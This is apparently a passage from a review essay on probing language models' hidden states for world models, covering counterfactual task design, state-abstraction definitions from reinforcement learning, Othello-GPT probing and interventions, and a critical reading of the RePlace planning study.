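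These results weaken the claim that the benchmark gives contaminated models no advantage. A researcher who used only shifts of 3 would be testing a familiar task with new items. The benchmark is also of little use for probing the open-weight models in the study. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B scored zero on all three shifts in the reported zero-shot results, and Qwen2.5-32B's best score was 14%.

A generator can also produce hidden rules. *Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Wan and Liu, 2026) describes objects by attributes that can be low, medium or high and labels them according to a rule. A made-up example is "yes if the temperature is high and the pressure is not high". The prompt contains 100 or 200 labelled objects, and the model must label a new one. Before using a set of examples, the researchers check that only one rule within the permitted class fits it. Otherwise, a model could label every example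 correctly by following another rule, and a probing study would have no reason to treat the experimenter's rule as the right one.

They tested four open-weight models, including versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 with at least 70 billion parameters. The models often labelled new objects accurately but could not state the complete rule, usually because they included irrelevant attributes or allowed too many levels. So even when the exact rule is unlikely to be in the training data, correct labels don't show that a model has found it. A model's hidden states may also contain information that is missing from its stated rule, and a probe could test for this.

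Li, Cao and Cheung also use a generator for RePlace. A generator is useful in almost any probing study because it supplies thousands of labelled items, but it can't make a task unfamiliar.

### When a new task is also harder

The main objection to all these constructions is that they change a task's difficulty along with its familiarity. Random strings may contain rare tokens, which models copy less reliably, and may split into tokens in odd ways. *Attend or Perish* gave the model one character per token because different ways of splitting the text would have changed the task. Unusual conventions can also require more steps. Base 11 has an extra digit symbol, and base 9 sums often have more digits than the same sums in base 10.

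Difficulty can lower accuracy even when familiarity stays the same. On problems that used the same shuffled alphabet, both GPT-4 and the human participants did worse with a two-place step than with a one-place step. A drop in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a model had memorised the familiar version.

Wu and colleagues deal with part of this objection by comparing two versions with the same structure and adding a test of the basic step, which they call a counterfactual comprehension check. For addition, the design looks like this:

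| | Base 10 | Base 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic step: which number comes after 38? | 39 | 40 |
| Full task: 27 + 62 | 89 | 100 |

A model that fails the basic step in base 9 may not have understood the instruction, so its failure on the full task is weak evidence about how it adds. GPT-4 usually passed these checks, so misunderstanding probably does not explain most of its drops in performance.

A high score on the check still allows for many errors on the full task. If the task takes k basic steps, and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, its expected accuracy is

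accuracy = pᵏ

With 95% accuracy per step, a model would solve a two-step problem about 90% of the time, but a ten-step problem only about 60% of the time. Occasional slips could plausibly lower accuracy that much on a letter-string problem with several positions to compare. Adding two-digit numbers takes only two columns, so accuracy per column would have to be about 45% for the total to be 20% (0.45² is roughly 0.2). Occasional slips therefore can't explain GPT-4's reported result in base 9. But the check only requires naming the next number, which is easier than adding a column and carrying, so it doesn't establish whether the model could add in that base.

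GPT-4o did the basic step of the Caesar cipher far more reliably than the full task. When Musawi and Lu asked it for a table of letter mappings before the answer, 99% of its tables for real-word texts were in a valid format, and all of those were correct. Yet with a shift of 6, it got only 10% of these texts right. The model produced the correct mapping but usually failed to apply it, which could be due to a lack of practice or because single letters are hard to handle inside longer tokens.

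Comparing two unfamiliar versions of a task can help separate these explanations. All the models in Wu and colleagues' study did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11. Bases 9 and 11 are closer to ordinary arithmetic, but bases 8 and 16 are more common in writing about computers. Base 8 doesn't seem enough easier than base 9 to explain this, so exposure is the better explanation. Similarly, guitar tunings further from the standard one were generally harder for the models, but GPT-4 did best on "drop D", a common alternative. These comparisons are more convincing than the drop in performance from base 10 alone, though they can't distinguish memorised answers from a procedure the model has practised more.

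A model's success on an unfamiliar version of a task is easier to interpret than its failure. If the model does as well on the unfamiliar version as on the familiar one, neither extra difficulty nor memorised answers to the familiar items can explain the result. Researchers should therefore look for a changed version that the model can still solve, and balance rare tokens, text length and the number of steps across the two versions. If the model can solve only the familiar version, and a probe also works only on that version, the probe may have detected memorisation, or the unfamiliar version may have been too hard for the model.

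## Why a new task must also separate types of abstraction

A task can be free of contamination and still give a probing result that fits two different conclusions. A model can represent the same situation in more or less detail, and on some tasks probing can't distinguish the details the model would represent regardless of the task from those it represents because the task needs them. Li, Cao and Cheung illustrate these levels of detail with a text about objects in boxes. A reader could record where each object is, or only how many objects each box holds. The locations are enough to answer many questions, including what the boxes will contain after someone moves the key to Box C. The counts only answer questions about how many objects there are, and they aren't enough to work out all the new counts after that move, because they don't show which box the key came from.

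The information an agent needs to keep can vary greatly between tasks. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) describes programs that condense an agent's history into a short record. For a task of finding and placing objects, the learned program kept the agent's location, the places it had searched, the target location, what it was carrying and the stage it had reached. For a classification task, the program kept a small model of which things existed and where they were. These records sit outside the language model, so they are not evidence about its hidden states.

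### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn to act from rewards, has exact terms for these differences. It describes a problem with four things:

- S, the set of possible world states
- A, the set of actions
- T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
- R(s, a), the reward for taking action a in state s

A problem with the four parts above is a Markov decision process (MDP). A state abstraction is a function φ that maps each state to an abstract state. It merges two states if it maps them to the same abstract state. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) brought together the existing definitions of such functions. Li, Cao and Cheung adapt three of these definitions for probing.

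The first is world-irrelevant abstraction. If φ merges s₁ and s₂, then for every action a and every abstract state x,

R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a)

Σ T(s′ | s₁, a) = Σ T(s′ | s₂, a)

where the sums run over all states s′ that φ maps to x. In words, merged states give the same reward for each action and the same chance of ending up in each abstract state. An agent that knows only the abstract state can therefore still predict what its actions will lead to, at that level of detail.

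The name is confusing because this abstraction preserves how the world works. "Irrelevant" refers to the details it discards, which make no difference to a model of the world. The original name was "model-irrelevant", which Li, Cao and Cheung changed to avoid confusion with language models.

The second is Q\*-irrelevant abstraction. Q\*(s, a) is the highest total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. If φ merges s₁ and s₂, then for every action a,

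Q\*(s₁, a) = Q\*(s₂, a)

This preserves how good each action is in the long run, but not what the world will look like after it.

The third is π\*-irrelevant abstraction, where π\*(s) is the optimal action in state s. If φ merges s₁ and s₂, then

π\*(s₁) = π\*(s₂)

so the agent knows the best thing to do next and possibly nothing more.

Each definition allows at least as much merging as the one before. States with the same rewards and transitions have the same long-run values, and states with the same long-run values have the same best action. But no definition requires an abstraction to merge states, so the raw state satisfies all three. A model that keeps every detail therefore also has the information for the best next action, and finding that action with a probe doesn't show that the model has discarded anything. The researcher also has to probe for details that only the finer abstractions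 preserve.

### Three versions of a container problem

In this invented example, Boxes A, B, C and D stand in a row. The agent is empty-handed at Box B, which contains a key. The agent can move one box left or right, and it can pick up or put down an object at its current box. It loses one point for each action, or two for an impossible action, which changes nothing. The problem ends when every object is in the correct box. There is also a ring, which is already in the correct box.

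| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key belongs in | Box C | Box C | Box D |
| The ring is, and belongs, in | Box A | Box D | Box A |
| Q\* of picking up the key | −3 | −3 | −4 |
| Q\* of moving left | −5 | −5 | −6 |
| Q\* of moving right | −5 | −5 | −6 |
| Best next action | Pick up the key | Pick up the key | Pick up the key |

Versions 1 and 2 differ only in where the ring is. The best plan never touches the ring, so each action has the same long-run value in both, and a Q\*-irrelevant abstraction can merge the two versions.

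A world-irrelevant abstraction can't merge versions 1 and 2, even though every action has the same penalty at first. After moving left in version 1, the agent is at the ring and can pick it up for a one-point penalty. In version 2, trying to pick up the ring at Box A brings a two-point penalty and changes nothing. The states after the move must therefore stay separate, so versions 1 and 2 must too. A world-irrelevant abstraction can discard the label on a box, for example. Renaming Box A "Crate A" throughout changes no reward or transition, since the agent moves by direction.

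In version 3, the key has to go one box further. The best next action is the same, but the plan takes four actions instead of three, so every value is a point lower. Only a π\*-irrelevant abstraction can merge this version with the others.

Suppose a researcher probes the hidden state from which the model chooses its first action. If she can recover the ring's location, the model has kept something that affects neither the best action nor the value of any action. If she can recover the length of the remaining plan but not the ring's location, the model seems to have kept roughly what a Q\*-irrelevant abstraction preserves. Either result applies only to the hidden state she probed. The model must compare the ring's location with the goal to determine that the ring is unimportant, so hidden states earlier in the prompt may well contain the location.

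### The condition on the task

Li, Cao and Cheung conclude that the abstract states at the three levels must differ. Otherwise, a successful probe may mean that the model tends to build a general picture of the world, or only that it needed the information to do the task. Stories with a single object would not meet this requirement. If the counts for three boxes are 0, 1 and 0, the object is in the second box, so a model that keeps only the counts also keeps the location.

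This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because a detail the task doesn't require can still be easy to guess from one it does. If a program that generates container problems puts the ring in the key's target box 90% of the time, a probe can locate the ring with 90% accuracy just by detecting where the key should go. The researcher should place the objects independently and report the probe's accuracy on problems where the coarser abstraction doesn't reveal the answer.

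### Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT is the best-known case to which Li, Cao and Cheung apply their condition. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained this eight-layer transformer from scratch on 20 million games of Othello. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The training games consisted of random legal moves, and the network received only the list of squares played.

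Contamination was not a problem here. The researchers made the training data themselves, and they trained another copy of the model without the games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of all possible games. On games this copy could not have seen, its top prediction was illegal 0.02% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network.

They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Probes with one hidden layer were wrong on 1.7% of squares at the best layer of the trained network, compared with about 26% for a network with random weights. Li, Hopkins and colleagues took this as evidence that a world model had emerged from training on moves alone.

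Li, Cao and Cheung object that most of the board can be worked out from the full set of legal moves. If so, the coarsest abstraction sufficient for the task is nearly identical to the board. In that case, a probe that finds the board can't show whether the network built a general model of its world or only what it needed to predict legal moves.

This claim is too strong for the late game. With five empty squares, there are at most 2⁵ = 32 possible sets of legal moves, too few to determine the colours of the other 59 discs. But a weaker version of the objection holds, because a network normally has to take account of many discs to work out which moves are legal. Any disc could be part of a line, and one that doesn't matter now may matter a few moves later. We would therefore expect a network that does this task well to represent much of the board, even if it represented only what the task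 required.

### What the interventions add

Intervention experiments also support the world-model reading. Li, Hopkins and colleagues adjusted the network's activations until the probe classified a chosen disc as the opposite colour. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both missing and illegal moves as errors. The network averaged 0.12 errors per case, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. On boards that no legal game could produce, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59.

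The original probes' results were still open to doubt, because a probe with a hidden layer might do some of the computation itself. Melanie Mitchell's essay *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* explains that a powerful enough probe could calculate the board from a compressed list of moves. Simple linear probes had done badly, with error rates above 20%.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had been trained on the wrong property. The network recorded whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear probes trained on these labels reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% for black and white. They could also change a disc's colour by adding a single vector to the hidden states at each layer, which left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72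 without the change. Mitchell writes that this result made her rethink her position, and that she and others tried to disprove it and failed.

These experiments are good evidence that the network uses the board, because memorised sequences could hardly explain correct predictions on boards that can't occur. But the experiments score the network only on legal moves, so they can detect only differences between boards that affect which moves are legal. Under both readings, a network would compute legal moves from a representation of the discs, so this evidence doesn't decide between them. The form of the representation also fits both readings, since the legality of a move depends on which discs are the player's own.

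The late game is more informative because the legal moves reveal less of the board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the network often computed the right legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board. The board probes also became less accurate towards the end. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network may not compute a perfect board when a simpler method is enough, which would support Li, Cao and Cheung's reading. Or it may have difficulty computing the board so late in the game and learn a different method to compensate. The network was still using the board, because altering discs in the second half of games changed the predictions correctly, with 0.112 errors per case compared with 1.988.

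### Boards that allow the same moves

A better way to distinguish the two readings is to compare different boards that have the same legal moves. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) did this with five types of network, including a transformer, that they had trained to predict Othello moves. They assigned every board a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned each network on a small sample of labelled games and looked at its predictions for other games. They repeated this with many random labellings. If a network uses the board when it learns a new task, it should consistently give two games the same label only when their boards are identical.

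All five networks made more similar predictions for two different boards when the boards allowed the same moves than when they didn't, and each difference was statistically significant. For a network whose task is to name any legal move, grouping boards by their legal moves is the π\*-irrelevant abstraction. In a second experiment, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to reproduce the board. Even when it got the board wrong, the board it produced often allowed the same moves as the real one.

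This is the most direct evidence for the task-driven reading, but boards with the same legal moves probably resemble each other in other ways, such as which squares are empty, and this could explain part of the similarity. A network may also encode the full board in its hidden states without using it when it learns a new task from a few examples, so Vafa and colleagues' results are compatible with the near-perfect linear probes.

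Their simpler task shows why the design condition matters. A marker moves left, moves right or stays put on a line of positions, and only moves off either end are illegal. With two or three positions, the legal moves identify the position exactly, but with five, the three middle positions all allow the same moves. The networks relied strongly on the marker's position when the line was short and less so as it got longer. One would expect this if they were partly grouping positions by legal moves, although a longer line is also harder to track. A test with only three positions could not have distinguished grouping by legal moves from tracking the exact position.

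Testing more networks doesn't remove the ambiguity if the task stays the same. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello. They report up to 99% accuracy in recovering the board layout and call this considerably stronger evidence for a world model. The result shows that the finding isn't peculiar to one small network, but all seven models learned to predict moves in the same game. *From Tokens to States* (2026) still describes Othello-GPT as the cleanest demonstration of a world model inside a language model, which is fair as a description of the probe's accuracy but doesn't account for this ambiguity.

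Judging a model by its outputs can have a similar limitation. *Tracking World States with Language Models* (Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test for chess that uses the legal moves that follow from a position and needs no access to activations. If two positions have the same legal continuations, such a test would not show whether the model distinguishes them internally.

Mitchell also asks how Othello-GPT computes the board. She describes a 2024 report in which student researchers found many narrow rules in the network, each covering a small part of the board. One neuron, for example, represented the rule that B4 is empty if it doesn't appear before A4 in the list of moves. She doubts that these rules amount to an abstract world model. State abstraction theory doesn't settle this, because it concerns which differences between states a representation preserves, and a large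 set of narrow rules could preserve all of them.

### Two studies of entity tracking

Li, Cao and Cheung also use their framework to explain why earlier studies of entity tracking (following what happens to the things in a text) seemed to disagree. In 2021, Li, Nye and Andreas recovered the states of objects from BART and T5. Li, Cao and Cheung report that Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster got negative results in 2023 in a similar but harder setting, which recast probing as predicting the next sentence. Li, Cao and Cheung argue that researchers had not controlled for how much of the world state each task required. In their view, probes find the variables that a model's task depends on, such as the colours of Othello discs, but miss variables the task doesn't depend on, such as the status of Kim and Schuster's entities.

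The 2021 result fits this account fairly well. The researchers had fine-tuned their models to continue game transcripts, and what can plausibly happen next in a game depends on where things are. For example, a player can't take a key from an empty chest. Much of the world state was therefore relevant to the task, so the probe's success can't show whether the models would have tracked objects that didn't matter. However, this fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation, since the probe still recovered much of the information without it. Pretraining may have led the models to track objects for a similar reason, because it also consists of predicting text.

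The beaker interventions in the 2021 study don't settle the matter either. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls the results tentative evidence that a model can approximately represent the state of the things a text describes. But the beaker interventions, like the Othello ones, tested whether the model used the information for the task it had learned.

The account is less convincing for the 2023 result. If the sentence that a model has to predict describes where an object is, the right answer depends on the object's location, so even a π\*-irrelevant abstraction has to preserve it. A failure would then mean that the model couldn't do the task, not that it had discarded an unnecessary detail. The greater difficulty of the setting could be enough to explain that failure. Li, Cao and Cheung present the 2021 and 2023 results as conflicting, but they don't spell out how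 their explanation accounts for the 2021 result. They apply it instead to a comparison of the 2023 study with Othello-GPT and a study of models trained on computer programs.

A researcher could test the explanation by giving one model the same stories with two questions, one about where an object is and one about how many objects a box holds. The question would have to come before the story to affect the hidden states within the story. Each move in the story would have to name the box that the object leaves, because otherwise the model would have to track locations to keep count. If a probe recovered the locations only when the question was about location, the difference between the tasks would explain the conflict. If the probe failed with both questions and the model also answered incorrectly, a lack of ability would be the better explanation.

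## The RePlace study: a new task, failed prompting and fine-tuned models

Li, Cao and Cheung designed a planning task, RePlace, in which each level of abstraction requires different facts. They gave it to open-weight models, first through a prompt and then after fine-tuning, and probed the hidden states for each fact. Prompting mostly failed. Their main finding is that capable models keep the facts they need to choose actions and drop most of the rest. The evidence for this comes largely from models fine-tuned to choose those actions.

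### The task and its two datasets

In one published example, five containers stand in a row: Bucket A (holding a car and a key), Basket A (a creature and a letter), Basket B (a beer), Crate A (a coat) and Basket C (a crown). The agent started at Basket B and has moved one step left. In the desired situation, the beer is in Crate A with the coat. The description of that situation leaves out the letter and the key, so under the task's instructions the agent should be holding them at the end. Everything else stays where it is.

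The agent has the same actions as in the earlier problem with the key and the ring, and it can hold several objects at once. Here it could take the letter, go left for the key, go right two steps for the beer, and carry the beer one step further to Crate A. The model must write the whole remaining plan, and a program translates its text back into actions.

The Gripper dataset consists of problems like this one. A program draws the containers, the objects and both situations at random, so that a solution takes two to six actions (although the example above takes nine if every step counts separately). The problems come in four kinds, in equal shares:

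- a plain version
- a version with rare nouns, colours, sizes and varied wording, which produces objects like "a small green petroleum"
- a version that doesn't state what the agent should be holding at the end
- a version that also lists actions already taken, so that the model has to work out the current situation

The Cook dataset moves the task to six rooms in a two-by-three grid. The objects are ingredients, and the agent can go north, south, east or west. Li, Cao and Cheung generated it with TextWorld, the software behind the game transcripts in the 2021 study of BART and T5. TextWorld normally describes the new situation after every action, but the researchers removed this feedback because it makes keeping track of the world too easy. Each dataset has 50,000 problems for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing.

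### Which facts belong to which abstraction

The table lists the facts that the researchers probed for, with their values in the example and the levels of abstraction that include them.

| Fact | In the example | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Name of each container | Bucket A is first, Basket A second, … | Raw state |
| Current location of each object | The key is in the first container, … | Raw, world-irrelevant |
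| Target location of each object | The beer belongs in the fourth container, … | Raw, world-irrelevant |
| Objects to hold at the end | Key, letter | Raw, world-irrelevant |
| Agent's position | Second container | Raw, world-irrelevant, Q\* |
| Objects the agent holds now | None | Raw, world-irrelevant, Q\* |
| Objects in the agent's container | Creature, letter | Q\* |
| Remaining stops | Here, one left, one right, two right | Q\* |
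| Next object to handle | Letter | Q\*, π\* |
| Direction of the next object | Here | π\* |

Only the two general levels include the crown's location, as with the ring's location in the earlier problem. The paper calls the Q\* and π\* levels goal-oriented.

Some of the labels depend on a choice between equally good plans. In the example, the agent could also fetch the key first and pick up the letter on the way back in the same number of steps, but the label for the next object is "letter". A model can learn such preferences from thousands of training solutions but can hardly infer them from two examples in a prompt. Prompted models are therefore probably at some disadvantage on the facts about the next action.

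### The probes and the recovery rate

The researchers took the last hidden state before the model writes its next actions. They tried three late layers and chose the sixth from the end, which worked best on the validation problems. The probes were two-layer neural networks. Single-layer probes did slightly worse on a few facts. For the fine-tuned Llama2-13b, for example, the score for objects in the agent's container fell from about 91 to 81.

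For a question such as whether the key is in the third container, the hidden state alone doesn't identify the object being asked about, so the researchers gave the probe a vector for the object as well. For some facts, this was the ordinary embedding of the word "key", which is the same in every problem. For others, it was the average of the model's activations wherever the prompt mentions the key. They chose whichever version made the last hidden state add the most to the score.

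The facts differ in how easy they are to guess, so they rescaled every score:

recovery rate = 100 × max(x − b, 0) / (1 − b)

Here x is the probe's score and b is the score of random guesses drawn in proportion to how often each answer occurs. If guessing scores 0.25 and the probe 0.70, the recovery rate is 100 × 0.45 / 0.75 = 60%.

A recovery rate above zero doesn't necessarily mean that the hidden state contains the fact. Suppose, for simplicity, that there are only two outcomes and the agent holds nothing in 70% of problems. Proportional guessing is right in 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of cases. A probe that always predicts "nothing" is right in 70%, so its recovery rate is 29% even though it uses no information from the model. Comparing the probe with always guessing the most common answer, as Li and Flanigan did for task accuracy, would avoid this problem.

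### Success with prompts and after fine-tuning

The prompts contained the instructions and two worked examples drawn at random from the training set. The researchers fine-tuned the models with one pass through 10,000 training problems, using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. They kept the training light to avoid changing the models' representations more than necessary. The table shows the percentage of Gripper problems for which the model's plan reached the desired situation, and the percentage for which it did so in the fewest possible actions.

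| Model | Prompted: success | Prompted: shortest plan | Fine-tuned: success | Fine-tuned: shortest plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b | 3.83 | 0.00 | 87.20 | 82.18 |
| Llama2-13b | 3.07 | 0.19 | 88.30 | 84.02 |
| Mistral-7b | 2.12 | 0.65 | 92.15 | 87.36 |
| Llama3-8b | 10.36 | 2.17 | 89.14 | 74.32 |
| Phi-3-medium | 18.78 | 8.33 | not reported | not reported |

Phi-3-medium, which the paper calls "Phi3-17b", was the only prompted model the researchers considered good enough for their purpose, though it failed more than 80% of problems. It did not do significantly better than chance on Cook, so they did not probe it there. The other four models solved about 2% of Cook problems when prompted and 65% to 87% after fine-tuning.

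Misreading the expected format can't fully explain the failures, because 62% of Llama2-13b's predictions met the task's constraints when it was prompted. But the results don't show that prompting can't solve the task in general, since the prompts included only two examples and the models date from 2023 and 2024.

### What the probes recovered

This table gives recovery rates on Gripper for some of the models. The last column is for a small transformer that the researchers trained from scratch on RePlace alone.

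| Fact | Llama2-13b prompted | Llama2-13b fine-tuned | Mistral prompted | Phi-3-medium prompted | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container names | 21.14 | 18.02 | 18.33 | 39.61 | 16.81 |
| Current object locations | 3.52 | 7.84 | 8.09 | 8.34 | 9.97 |
| Target object locations | 11.13 | 10.52 | 12.08 | 10.93 | 13.19 |
| Objects to hold at the end | 6.60 | 6.31 | 5.50 | 6.38 | 6.06 |
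| Agent's position | 16.82 | 97.51 | 59.04 | 75.73 | 93.18 |
| Objects held now | 31.97 | 29.21 | 31.03 | 28.69 | 27.38 |
| Objects in the agent's container | 43.95 | 90.86 | 54.42 | 42.57 | 74.28 |
| Remaining stops | 0.00 | 58.71 | 9.55 | 8.45 | 13.59 |
| Next object | 11.55 | 79.60 | 32.46 | 36.91 | 3.45 |
| Direction of the next object | 17.51 | 91.71 | 46.34 | 59.73 | 53.87 |

Fine-tuning Llama2-13b raised recovery of the next object's direction from 17.51% to 91.71%, but recovery of current object locations only from 3.52% to 7.84%. The pattern was the same for the other fine-tuned models and on Cook, where recovery rose from 9.59% to 88.39% for the direction and from 6.59% to 10.06% for the locations. Li, Cao and Cheung conclude that models that do the task reasonably well tend to maintain a goal-oriented abstraction and leave out most of the world's state and dynamics.

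The reported averages for each level understate this contrast. For the fine-tuned Llama3-8b, they are 87.8% for π\*, 73.0% for Q\*, 30.6% for the world-irrelevant abstraction and 28.5% for the raw state. The agent's position, at nearly 99%, raises the averages for both general levels because it counts towards them as well as Q\*. Apart from the container names, the three facts that belong to the general levels but not to Q\* average only about 8%.

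One fact, what the agent is holding, doesn't fit the account. An agent needs to know this to put the object down, so it belongs to the Q\* level, and the paper lists it among the successes. But its recovery rate is about 30% in every model, including a 70-million-parameter Pythia model that shows almost no sign of representing the task, and fine-tuning Llama2-13b slightly lowered it. Because the rate hardly varies between good and bad models, it may come from a common answer such as "nothing", as in the example above, and not from the hidden states.

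Something similar may have happened with the container names. The paper takes recovery rates of 15% to 20% as a sign that models don't fully discard this irrelevant detail. But in all the published Gripper examples, the letters run in order from left to right, so Basket B never comes before Basket A. A probe could beat random guessing by learning this convention. Phi-3-medium's 39.61% is too far above the other models' rates for this convention to be the whole explanation.

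The high score for the next object's direction is less impressive than it looks, because the model uses this hidden state to produce its next words, such as "move left" or "grab the letter". If it usually gets them right, the direction almost has to be recoverable from the state. Li, Cao and Cheung expect at least the π\* facts to be readable from any model that excels at the task.

The remaining stops are better evidence of planning because they include containers that the agent will visit later. Their recovery rate rose from zero to 58.71%. The researchers trained a separate probe for each stop but reported one figure for all of them. The first stop is nearly the same as the next action, so the later stops may be less recoverable than this figure suggests.

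### Locations in the object words

The locations missing from the last hidden state were present elsewhere in the same model. When the researchers gave the probes only the fine-tuned Llama2-13b's activations at the object words, the recovery rate was 95.71% for current locations and 95.18% for target locations. Adding the last hidden state lowered both figures by about two points. The recovery rate for container names was 100% when the probes used activations at the words of those names.

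The paper describes the general abstractions as "mostly suppressed during decoding" (while the model writes its answer). This is true of the last hidden state, but not of the whole network. Attention can bring in information from earlier tokens, so the model can retrieve the key's location at the word "key" when the answer requires it. There is little need to copy every location into the last hidden state in advance.

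*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) reports a comparable arrangement in multi-step code writing, where models kept to a goal over many steps without carrying an updated state forward. At each step they recomputed the goal and the progress made, and compared the two to select the next operation. If the models in RePlace work similarly, a probe on the last hidden state would miss much of the information they can use.

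The high recovery from the object words is not strong evidence of a world model either. The prompt contains the phrase "Bucket A is occupied by a car, a key", so the container's name appears shortly before the word "key". Because the model processes text from left to right, the activations at "key" can encode the key's initial location, but not its location after the agent moves it.

The 90.86% score for objects in the agent's container is not directly comparable with the 7.84% score for locations, because the probe received the activations at the object words for the former and ordinary word embeddings for the latter. From the object words alone, recovery of the objects in the agent's container was 42.46%, and adding the last hidden state raised it to 92.11%. The researchers infer that the model combines the objects' locations with the agent's position and then discards the locations.

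But the probe itself could have combined the object's location with the agent's position. It had the first from the object word and the second from the last hidden state, and only had to check whether they matched. The Phi-3-medium result shows that this doesn't happen automatically, because the agent's position was fairly easy to recover (75.73%) but the score for objects in the agent's container was only 42.57%. Repeating the test with ordinary word embeddings would show how much of the fact is in the last hidden state itself.

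Probe results also depend on when the model's activations are read. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) probed GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model, on a navigation task, before and after the model had reasoned in writing. The immediate next action was easier to recover after the reasoning, while longer stretches of the route were easier to recover before it. The paper suggests that reasoning may shift the emphasis of the model's representations from the environment to the next action. RePlace's probes read late layers just before the model acts, where one would expect the next action to dominate.

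### Changing what the task requires

If fine-tuned models keep the information their goal requires, changing the goal should change what they keep. Li, Cao and Cheung tested this with colour, which is irrelevant to the goal in ordinary Gripper. In a variant called ColorGripper, each object has a required colour, and the agent can paint objects in its container a different colour, choosing from red, blue, green and yellow. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Llama2-13b on each version of the task and probed both copies for two facts.

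| Fact | Fine-tuned on Gripper | Fine-tuned on ColorGripper |
|---|---|---|
| Colour of an object | 0.00 | 1.92 |
| Whether an object in the agent's container is not a given colour | 0.00 | 37.70 |

The second fact determines whether painting is legal, so it belongs to the Q\* level in ColorGripper. It became partly recoverable when the task required it, but colour in general did not. Both copies started from the same model, so this is the study's best evidence that the task's demands determine what the last hidden state contains. However, the recovery rate of 37.70% is modest, and the paper doesn't report how well the model learned to paint.

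In another variant, the researchers used training solutions that included random legal moves that did not lead towards the goal. They wanted to see whether more exploration would give the model a more general picture of the world, but it did not. In Llama3-8b, average recovery fell from 87.8% to 72.1% for π\* and from 73.0% to 63.3% for Q\*, and the world-irrelevant average fell slightly, from 30.6% to 27.4%.

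This result is less surprising than the paper suggests. Detours change which actions the model has to imitate, but they don't require the model to know more about distant objects. Whether the agent can pick something up depends only on the container it is at. A training task that required the model to report where every object is would better test whether fine-tuning can produce a general representation.

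Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) later did find a benefit from random exploration in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*. They fine-tuned versions of the open-weight model gemma2-9b-instruct on plans for two planning environments. They trained some versions on near-shortest plans from a standard planner and others on random walks, including walks altered so that they never returned to an earlier state. Training data that covered more of the possible states generally improved recovery of the world model, both on problems like those in training and on different ones.

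The two results are compatible because the experiments differ. Emami and colleagues set the goal of each random walk to wherever it ended, so every plan reached its goal, whereas RePlace's random moves were detours from a goal fixed beforehand. The probes also measured different things. Emami and colleagues added a possible next action to a partial plan, read the hidden states at the words of that action, and tested whether they encoded the action's validity and facts about the state. Mentioning an action may lead the model to represent facts about the objects involved that it would not otherwise represent at the end of the text. The facts that make an action valid are also largely what RePlace calls goal-oriented.

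### Whether fine-tuning created the representation

Fine-tuning on optimal plans rewards a model only for producing the best next action, so the goal-oriented pattern may be a product of that training. The colour experiment supports this explanation, since the relevant fact was absent from the copy trained on ordinary Gripper but present in the one trained on painting.

The results from the small transformer support this as well. It was trained only on RePlace problems, so it can't have brought goal-oriented habits from pretraining. Recovery was still 93.18% for the agent's position and 53.87% for the direction of the next object, so training on this task is enough to create at least part of the pattern. Recovery of the next object itself was only 3.45%, compared with about 80% for the fine-tuned language models. Pretraining may have helped those models, but they are also much larger.

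Li, Cao and Cheung answer this objection by saying that "advanced pre-training" has a similar effect. Their evidence is mainly the prompted Phi-3-medium. This is the right kind of comparison, because they didn't train that model on RePlace, but the results are weak. Averaging the figures in the table by level gives 38% for Q\* and 26% for the world-irrelevant abstraction, a gap of about 12 points. In the fine-tuned Llama3-8b, the gap is 42 points. Phi-3-medium also had a higher recovery rate for container names, which are no use for the task, than for the next object.

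Prompted Mistral complicates the comparison. It solved 2.12% of the problems, so by the paper's account it should not preserve any abstraction well. But recovery was 46.34% for the direction of the next object and 59.04% for the agent's position. Its Q\* average exceeds its world-irrelevant average by about 14 points, a slightly larger gap than Phi-3-medium's. So a model can show a somewhat goal-oriented pattern without succeeding at the task, at least as the researchers measured it.

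Mistral's low success rate is consistent with its readable hidden states, because a plan succeeds only if every action works, whereas a probe is tested only on the next action. A model that got each action right half the time would complete a five-action plan about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). Success on whole plans is thus a poor test of whether a model has begun to represent a problem, and researchers who screen models by it could discard some worth probing. Accuracy on the next action would be a fairer criterion.

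It's also unclear why Phi-3-medium did better than the other prompted models. Its training text isn't public, so outsiders can't check whether it had more practice on planning puzzles or was more capable in general. The paper's comparison across pretrained models, from Pythia-70m through the smaller Phi-3 to Phi-3-medium, has the same problem. The models differ in both size and training data, and either could have made goal-oriented facts easier to recover.

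The study did not include interventions. In an appendix on limitations, Li, Cao and Cheung acknowledge that they can't ensure that models use the abstractions the probes find, and that they did not examine how models produce them. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) offers a checklist for suspected world models, including whether they are learned, causal and nontrivial. RePlace provides no evidence of causality. An obvious next experiment would be to change the agent's recovered position and check whether the plan changes to match.

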